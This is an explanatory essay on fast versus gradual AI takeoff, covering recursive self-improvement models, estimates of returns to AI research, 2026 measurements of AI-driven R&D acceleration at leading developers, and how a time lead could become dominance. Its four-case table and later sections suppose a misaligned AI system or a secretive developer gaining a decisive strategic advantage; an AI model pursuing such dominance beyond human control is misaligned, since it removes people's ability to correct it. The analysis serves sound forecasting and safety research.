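# How AI developers plan for fast and gradual takeoff

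## What fast and gradual takeoff mean, and why a developer's plan depends on them

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Nobody knows how long it will last, but the companies that build the most capable systems have to plan for it anyway. A company that finishes training a model clearly stronger than its rivals' models can release it, keep it in-house to speed up its own research, share it with a government or other developers, or wait. If takeoff is gradual and AI improves over years, a lead of a few months is an ordinary commercial advantage, and a release earns money and exposes the model's faults while they are still fairly easy to fix. If takeoff is fast and AI goes from matching good researchers to outclassing them all within a few months, the company that keeps its model for research may end up too far ahead for anyone to catch up,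 and nobody may get the chance to correct a fault the company overlooked.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work, though definitions differ slightly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, defines it as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, sets a higher threshold, requiring performance at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and much of the worry about a fast takeoff is that alignment work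 will not keep up.

### Where the idea comes from

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that would leave human intelligence far behind. People now usually call this process recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI does the research that produces its more capable successors. Good's argument doesn't specify how fast this would happen, and it would still hold if a machine needed ten years to design a slightly better one.

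The philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to supply the timetable in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. He then wrote the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

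Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, because success would attract money and talent. He called a later point crossover, after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement, so effort grows along with intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays constant, the equation gives exponential growth, and if recalcitrance falls, growth is faster still. But if each gain makes the next one proportionally harder, intelligence grows only linearly, even with the feedback loop. Bostrom thought recalcitrance would probably hold steady or drop, since a nearly finished system might lack only one insight, or might still be able to improve by reading the whole internet and using much more hardware. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff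 was likely, without ruling out a slow one.

*Superintelligence 6* raises doubts about crossover, the point at which a system supplies most of what goes into its own improvement. In its example, Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster. If Google's staff spend half a percent of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05 percent of its labour, and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Every company that uses its own products has a loop of this kind, and none of these loops causes an explosion. An explosion requires crossover, and Bostrom's chapter offers little help in judging how near that is. A reader commenting under the summary adds that it would be odd for cheap hardware and unread text to still be available when AI reaches human level, since developers would presumably have used them up by then.

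For planning, Bostrom's bands matter less than whether institutions can respond while the change is happening. In a fast takeoff, they don't have time to. Minutes or days would certainly be too short, and several months would be too short for most legislatures. A gradual takeoff (many texts call it "slow" or "soft") takes years and passes through weaker systems that people outside the laboratories can see and study. Bostrom's moderate band includes both fast and gradual takeoffs in this sense.

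Institutions can fall behind even when the change takes years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes what would happen if AI squeezed a century of technological progress into a decade while people still thought at their usual pace. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to reply to Khrushchev. The paper also gives a real example of a rigid schedule. In 2020 the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the rules require at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

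### One project or the whole economy

How fast AI improves is a separate question from who improves along with it. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had the classic argument about the second question, first on a blog in 2008 and then in a live debate in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Yudkowsky defended a scenario nicknamed "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team finds some deep insights and builds an AI that can reprogram itself, and the AI outgrows the rest of the world. Hanson thought this was improbable, but possible and worth some people devoting their careers to.

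Hanson relied mostly on historical examples. He described an imaginary firm, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries, and asked what would make an investor believe in it. The nearest real attempt he knew of was Douglas Engelbart's. In a 1968 demonstration, Engelbart's team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, which it had built partly to make itself more productive. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came to dominate an industry. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones come from a big community of builders and users. He found that the pioneers of farming and industry didn't take over either. Where farming spread, the invading farmers seem to have supplied only about 20 to 50 percent of the later population,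 because the locals copied them. Britain began the Industrial Revolution but gained rather little on the rest of Western Europe. Hanson expected software copies of human brains to be the first technology to arrive, and he found it hard to see how the leading project could be much more than a year ahead.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was weak because his team produced only a small share of the progress it relied on. If a team produces 1 percent of that progress and becomes 50 percent more productive, overall progress speeds up by only half a percent. An AI that did the research itself would apply each gain to nearly all of its own progress. Yudkowsky also doubted that AI projects could trade improvements the way firms trade parts, since each project wrote its own code and the contents of one AI would make little sense to another. Nor did he think that many less capable minds could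 necessarily match a more capable one, since four chimpanzees do not add up to a human even though a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

Both men could accept that a project pulls away from the world only if most of its progress comes from inside the project, but they disagreed about whether that would ever be true. Hanson's examples are all tools that still needed people to do the inventing, so they are weaker evidence about a tool that can replace the inventor. The idea that a small team in a basement could pull away looks less plausible now. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the computing power behind notable frontier training runs (those for models at or near the highest capability yet reached) has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and small teams do not keep up with that. If a single project does pull away, it will more likely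 belong to a very large company or a state.

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, restated the case for gradual takeoff in 2018, relying less on history and more on engineering. He argued that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that a somewhat worse AGI would have nearly as much effect as a real one. He therefore expected weaker systems to have already thrown the world into upheaval by the time AGI arrives. He thought the best objection was the gap between chimpanzees and humans, where a modest biological change turned a minor animal into a dominant one. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, whereas developers optimise every version of an AI for usefulness.

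Christiano also gave a test, under which a takeoff is gradual if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even this takeoff, which he called "slow", would mean growth of about 19 percent a year, several times what the world economy has ever sustained. Christiano thought a gradual takeoff more likely, but *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a later round of the same argument, reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

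### Three questions in one word

People who say they expect a fast takeoff may mean that capability will grow quickly, that it will jump, or that one actor will end up holding it. Yudkowsky's basement scenario includes all three, which may be why the term came to cover them together, but they don't have to occur together.

AI progress can be fast without a sudden jump. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about a forecasting model by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The model includes no sudden leap, yet it projects only about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with clearly superhuman systems following within another year. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by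 how many years of progress at the earlier rate it delivers at once, so a ten-year jump delivers a decade of progress at once. The group found no convincing argument that a large jump is more likely with AI than the very low base rate for all technologies suggests, though it considers the question open. A jump is dangerous mainly because it removes the developer's warning, since tests on last month's model would then reveal little about this month's.

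Rapid growth can also be widely shared. Hanson noted that each major economic transition, such as farming and industry, multiplied the growth rate a hundredfold or more. If the next one did the same to an economy growing at 3 percent a year, world output would double about every three months. Few governments could legislate at that pace, but in Hanson's scenario the growth is spread across a whole trading economy rather than held by a single firm.

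The arithmetic is awkward for Hanson, because a one-year lead that survived into such a boom would amount to four doublings. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used this kind of reasoning to argue that even gradual progress could end with one winner. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder prevail over all rivals combined. Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's slogan that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years before. At the higher speeds, those 30 years become between four months and three years, and a company that "goes quiet" and hoards its discoveries might build up a lead of that size. He put the chance at 30 percent or more. In *Review of Soft Takeoff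 Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later called one of his key arguments "importantly flawed" and offered an improved version, so the number deserves little weight, though the possibility does not depend on it.

Still, speed and concentration are related. In a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Christiano agreed that very fast change could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

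### Inside the laboratory and outside it

A takeoff can also be well advanced in a laboratory before it has much visible effect on the economy. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society. Answers to a 2023 survey of AI researchers suggest how far apart these stages can seem. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The wording of such questions affects the answers considerably, but it probably doesn't account for the whole 69-year gap.

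The delay can also make the change outside the developer more abrupt. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. While the AI part is small, even very rapid growth in it barely changes the total. By the time the total grows noticeably faster, AI is close to transforming everything. The takeoff could then count as fast by Christiano's test even though the technology had improved steadily for years. A government that waits for the growth figures would learn of the change much later than the developer, which would have seen it in its unreleased models.

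The need for physical experiments may delay AI's effects on the wider world. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that a superintelligence that needed new physical technology would have to wait for experiments. In his simulations, an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis took about 9 units of time to finish its discoveries in a digital setting and 902 in a physical one. This difference largely reflects his assumptions that each physical test takes 100 times as long and that intelligence can't shorten it. That is reasonable for drug trials but, as Luuk accepts, much less so for software, and AI research is largely software. AI research could therefore advance quickly, over months, while its effects on medicine and manufacturing take years.

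### Four cases

A takeoff can be fast or gradual, and it can produce one winner or distributed progress, so a developer has four cases to plan for. In a one-winner scenario, one developer, state or AI system becomes dominant, while under distributed progress several developers and countries stay close in capability. There is no separate row for jumps because a large enough jump makes a takeoff fast.

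| Case | Main danger | Time left to correct mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, one winner | A misaligned system, or the few people who control an aligned one, gains a decisive strategic advantage | Days to months; a mistake in the leading system may be permanent |
| Fast, distributed | Many actors acquire dangerous technologies sooner than governments can make rules, and none dares to slow down alone | Months; developers can learn from each other's failures, but laws come late |
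| Gradual, one winner | A leader builds up a hidden advantage while its public products look ordinary | Years at first, then very little once rivals can no longer catch up |
| Gradual, distributed | Competition wears away safeguards and human control in small steps, none of them alarming enough to stop | Years, with repeated chances, if anyone acts on the warnings |

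## How AI that does AI research could speed up progress, and what has been measured

Whether a takeoff lasts months or years depends largely on how the pace of AI research changes once AI does most of it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets out the case for a sharp acceleration and reviews the evidence. Its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The paper focuses on software, meaning the algorithms, data and code that turn computing power into capability. A developer can use better software almost as soon as it exists, but usually has to wait years for the new factories that better chips require.

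### The feedback loop and its equation

The loop begins when a developer has a model that can do part of its researchers' work. The developer runs many copies of the model to write code, run experiments and look for better ways to train models. Some of their discoveries let the developer train a more capable model on the same chips, and others let it run more copies on those chips. The developer then uses the improved model for the next round.

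Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run enough copies of an expert-level model to match a workforce of about 20 million AI researchers, with a possible tenfold error in either direction. Leading developers now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate starts from the roughly 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that OpenAI can generate in a day. It divides that by 500,000, which is about how many tokens models produced on a set of AI research tasks in runs of up to eight hours, roughly one researcher's working day. The estimate assumes that an expert-level model would cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would use all its capacity for running models on AI research.

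Economists describe progress of this kind with a standard growth equation:

dA/dt = k R^λ A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency, or how much a developer gets out of a fixed amount of computing power. R is research effort, and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps at any given moment. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is lower, the rate less than doubles because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. When β is positive, a research staff of fixed size improves the software by a smaller percentage each year. The equation is a more exact version of Bostrom's fraction, with R^λ as the optimisation power and β governing the recalcitrance.

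As long as people do the research, R grows slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the growth of worldwide research effort at less than 5 percent a year. If AI does all the research, R grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting a multiple of A in place of R, and dividing by A to get a growth rate, gives:

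(1/A) dA/dt = c A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, every doubling takes less time than the one before. Researchers usually state this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β, and call r the returns to research effort. Suppose that the first doubling takes 12 months:

| λ | β | r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
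| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 9.1 months |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 12 months | 14.8 months | 18.2 months |

In both cases AI does all the research, achieving full recursive self-improvement, but progress speeds up only in the first. In the second, the AI workforce keeps growing, but too slowly to make up for the increasing difficulty of the work, so progress can slow down.

The first case can't continue forever either. The doublings shorten so steadily that efficiency would become infinite after about 93 months, which is physically impossible. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, and that nobody knows how much improvement is available before then. They also note that economists have tested equations like this one on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an explosion.

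### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r from past progress in three subfields of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration. But the 90 percent intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last lies entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues average the results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and set the first doubling at 4.5 months. The second doubling then takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

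The r in this calculation is almost the same as in the first row of the table, where the growth rate would need about seven years to rise tenfold. The time here is shorter partly because the first doubling is shorter and partly because λ and β are both about twice as large. This roughly doubles the gap between them, which determines how much each doubling shortens the next. A developer who knows r can therefore tell whether progress will accelerate, but not how soon. The starting pace is also uncertain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, which is a doubling every 7.6 months. With that starting pace, the 17 months become about 29.

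A λ of 1.4 is also hard to believe. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues expect additional researchers to get in each other's way. Computing power probably grew along with the number of researchers in the years that supplied the data, so some of the progress attributed to researchers came from more computing power. If so, the true r is lower than estimated. Other errors make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. They also treat a more capable model as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary researchers, when one brilliant researcher may do what any number of mediocre ones cannot.

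In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought tried to estimate how large such an explosion would be before it ran into limits. They guessed that it would have about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten. Three years of progress in one would be too fast for most legislatures to keep up with, but much slower than what Good or Yudkowsky imagined.

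### Chips, time and the work left to people

The equation's most serious omission is probably computing power, which researchers need to test their ideas. If a developer's human researchers already keep its chips busy, adding a million AI researchers will mostly lengthen the wait to run experiments, although the AI researchers may choose better experiments.

How far research labour can replace chips depends on how large the experiments have to be. If a small model reliably shows what will work in a large one, a developer with plenty of researchers and few chips can still make progress. But some methods, such as the transformer, the design that underlies current language models, bring large gains when a developer trains with a lot of computing power and relatively small gains when it trains with little. Whitfill and Wu (2025) analysed the limited data on this question. According to Chan and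 colleagues' summary of the result, a software-only explosion is not possible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not change this, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for full training runs by the same proportion. Nobody has yet established whether experiments have to grow in this way.

Experiments also take time, and a frontier training run can last three months or more. Luuk assumed in his November 2026 simulations that intelligence cannot shorten a test, so it can speed up research only by choosing better hypotheses to test, and only up to a limit. In these simulations, an agent that deliberately picks the best hypothesis 90 percent of the time can be at most nine times as fast as one that does so 10 percent of the time. The advantage approaches nine times only when most hypotheses are worthless,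 and it nearly disappears when almost all of them are worth testing.

Luuk's delays matter less for quick digital work, though they still matter for a three-month training run. However, his model assumes that a test always takes the same amount of time, and AI researchers can shorten theirs by finding more efficient training methods. Developers can also keep improving a model they have already trained instead of starting again. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much time these workarounds can save.

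Training data could run short as well as computing power. Internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly got around this by letting models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. The same method suits AI research because a model can test whether a change helps. It works less well in biology, where feedback is slower and more expensive.

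Finally, people may still do some of the work. If AI did 90 percent of the research instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go at most ten times as fast, or a hundred times if people did only 1 percent. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) found that automation could in principle advance quickly enough to overcome this limit, but they assumed that AI was also automating hardware research. There is little evidence about which tasks people will keep longest.

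### Measurements from outside the developers

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of AI's ability to do long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, called the 50 percent time horizon. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50 percent of the time, measured by how long the experts take.

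In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in the earlier trend. The best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours. If the newer trend continued until mid-2028, the horizon would be roughly 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work. Chan and colleagues make a similar projection and note that many AI research projects take no more time than that.

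A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, so a developer can't leave it alone for 27 hours and rely on the result. The tasks also have answers that a computer can check. When METR tried tasks without such answers, the models did much worse, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This weakness matters for the feedback loop because, when chips are scarce, a developer most needs good judgement about which experiments to run.

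Another measurement comes from pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated from this record, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the computing power and data used, would suggest a slowdown instead. More chips, better data and better algorithms can all lower loss, so the record alone cannot show that AI systems doing research were responsible. It also covers only one developer and one kind of text.

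### Measurements from inside

Anthropic has published the most detail about its own research. *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code and not their value. The time engineers spend on other work also limits the gain. If writing code used to take half of an engineer's time, writing it instantly could only double what the engineer gets done.

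Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff to compare their output using its Mythos Preview model with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thinks the real figure was somewhat lower. Surveys like this are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised the sample size and wording of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, and noted that people find it difficult to judge how much AI speeds them up.

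Anthropic's tests show where its models are strong. In one, Claude has to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. In another, agents worked on the AI safety problem of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

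Anthropic has some evidence on research judgement too. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the company's best model five months earlier. This shows improvement from one model to the next, but not that the model has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when they had gone wrong.

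A model can write most of the code without doing most of the research. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's count, AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March. That share is still far below the 80 percent for code.

None of these figures measures how fast the models themselves are improving, which matters most for takeoff. METR tried to measure that during eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its staff saw internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Their main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving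 Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

The estimate depends on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since the index has no natural unit, "twice as fast" means twice as many points a year, and nobody knows whether later points are worth as much as earlier ones. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when models from all developers are included. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for this gap. Earlier figures may have understated Anthropic's progress, or Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

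Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, there are reasons to take the result seriously. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's own private figures were also close to METR's. In a public document in August, the company said that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators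 in the private version of that document.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, if AI plausibly caused it. Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

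### Whether the acceleration will continue

Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Compounding means that r exceeds 1. METR's measurement doesn't directly show whether it does, because progress could either keep accelerating or soon level off after a single doubling of the pace.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) sees strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. He divides the loop into three links. Better models provide more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks the first link is much stronger than he did before. Limited computing power could weaken the second. The pace of progress doubled without faster growth in computing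 power, so Davidson rules out the view that chips were already a strict limit, though they could still become one later. He thinks the third link is a little stronger than he had believed, partly because some recent progress came simply from new training methods that worked well.

Even without compounding, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, so a decade's worth of progress would take between three and five years. This would be a gradual takeoff, but he thinks it is already faster than society can handle.

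The evidence from the other leading developers is thinner and less consistent. OpenAI reports that it uses AI in almost every part of the company, including to train and evaluate new models. But according to Chan and colleagues, its GPT-6 still failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly accelerated its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) says that the laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

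In an interview that The News International published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. This is hard to reconcile with the October statement. He may have been using the term loosely, for any help that AI gives in building its successors, or the situation may have changed in a few weeks. The October statement deserves more weight because it came with measurements. It also shows that a company can hand most of its coding to AI without improving its models any faster.

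### What this means for the four cases

The evidence makes both fast cases more likely than they seemed a year ago. The leading developers have built much of the feedback loop, and at Anthropic it appears to be working without having reached the limits that sceptics expected it to reach first. A fast takeoff is still far from certain. It requires r to stay above 1 when people are no longer part of the loop and the supply of chips grows no faster than it does now, and nobody has observed those conditions. If experiments turn out to need ever more computing power, progress could level off at two or three times its old pace.

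The gradual, distributed case is weakened the most, because it depends on everyone seeing the intermediate systems in time to respond. Anthropic's acceleration is much harder to see in its public models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at the public models could see a single step up with the release of Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. This lack of visibility also makes the gradual, one-winner case somewhat more likely, since the main danger in that case is an advantage that builds up inside a company while its products look ordinary.

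The measurements are less informative about how many developers will stay close to the front. Any company with a strong model and enough chips could use the model to speed up its AI research, so several could accelerate together. But the faster progress becomes, the further behind a given delay leaves a developer. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, were four months behind the best closed ones. If the leaders were moving ten times as fast, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of progress at today's rate.

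## When a lead in time becomes dominance, and the case for racing

The value of a head start depends on how much progress fits into it. Suppose that capability doubles every D months and that a rival follows the leader's path L months later. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D)

A lead of three months gives these results:

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times |
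| 3.6 months | 1.8 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| 0.25 months (about a week) | 4,096 times |

The second row uses METR's latest doubling time for the length of task that models can complete. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) makes a similar calculation with slightly older data. It finds that open-weight models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months on METR's measure, and that the closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months. The closed models could therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.3 times as long.

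A fixed lead also becomes more valuable as the doublings get shorter. In the accelerating projection by Chan and colleagues, a three-month lead is worth a factor of about 1.6 at the start. The same lead is worth a factor of about 14 seventeen months later. This assumes that the rival automates its research three months after the leader and has as many chips. With fewer chips, the rival would also fall more than three months behind.

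### Turning capability into power

What a factor of eight means depends on what is doubling. If it is software efficiency, the leader can run eight times as many copies of an equally capable AI on the same chips. If it is the length of the tasks AI can complete, the leader's models can do a job that takes a person eight days, while the rival's can do a job that takes one. Neither figure is enough to predict who would win a war or corner a market.

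In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough for dominance. They imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. The owner of a level 30 AI might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Advocates of racing tend to assume that at some level, AI gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage even over rivals one level below. The paper also cites work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies. That work suggests that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, which software alone doesn't produce.

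A short lead in designing a weapon matters less when the weapon takes years to build. Suppose a leader designs a new weapon three months before its rival, and each side then needs two years to build the factories. The leader gets the weapon three months early, and the rival has had two years to watch the factories go up. The lead helps only if the leader can win the whole contest in those three months. Chan and colleagues add that regulation and supply chains for specialised materials could cause further delays. A short lead is therefore most dangerous where software can do the damage directly. They note that a state might turn a modest lead into a decisive one in cyberspace, where an attack needs no factory.

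### What shrinks a lead and what widens it

AI developers have many ways to catch up with each other. In *AI #162*, a spring 2026 newsletter, Mowshowitz asks why the leading models stay so close together. Sometimes developers can catch up once a competitor shows that something is possible. After OpenAI revealed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, several companies worked out the main idea and copied it. Engineers also change employers and take what they know with them. Companies also train their models on the outputs of better ones, a practice called distillation, which Mowshowitz says is common among Chinese developers.

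Theft could remove a lead much faster, because a thief who copies a model's weights (its trained parameters) gets the finished product. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which only the top level can stop the best-resourced state operations. They report that experts generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and they doubt that a few months' work could get a company to level 4 or 5. But a thief also needs the skill to improve the model and the chips to run it. A country with a seventh of the leader's computing power could run about a seventh as many AI researchers, so it would probably start falling behind again.

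Computing power also widens a lead, because a developer with more of it can do bigger training runs, more experiments and run more AI researchers. Secrecy helps too, because rivals can't distill a developer's best model or use it for their own research if it stays in-house. Anthropic kept its Mythos model mostly internal for a time in early 2026. In a leaked draft, it attributed this to the model's high running costs and hacking ability, so it was not necessarily seeking dominance, but the decision could still have widened its lead. Secrecy is hard to maintain, however. The source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked in the same week as the draft.

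Keeping a model in-house costs a developer revenue that could have paid for more chips. The lost revenue matters less in a fast takeoff, when a few months of faster research may be worth more than the sales.

A government can also lengthen its developers' lead by slowing foreign competitors. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Chinese companies stayed close to the frontier with the help of smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented in data centres just outside China, and the outputs of American models. In November 2026 the US government and American developers moved to block all three. Measures like these add months to the American lead without American developers having to go faster, though they may also convince China that it is in a race.

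### The leads of late 2026

The two best public models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. The previous generation was also close. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Mozilla equates eight points on this index with about four months, so this two-point gap would be about one month.

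Despite the tie, the models may differ in usefulness. Hong reports that when the research group Epoch AI graded models on tasks from its own work, Astra averaged 17 percentage points lower than Fable. Neither model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In Lee's breakdown of the earlier models, OpenAI led in mathematics and Anthropic in software engineering. The software lead probably matters more for the feedback loop.

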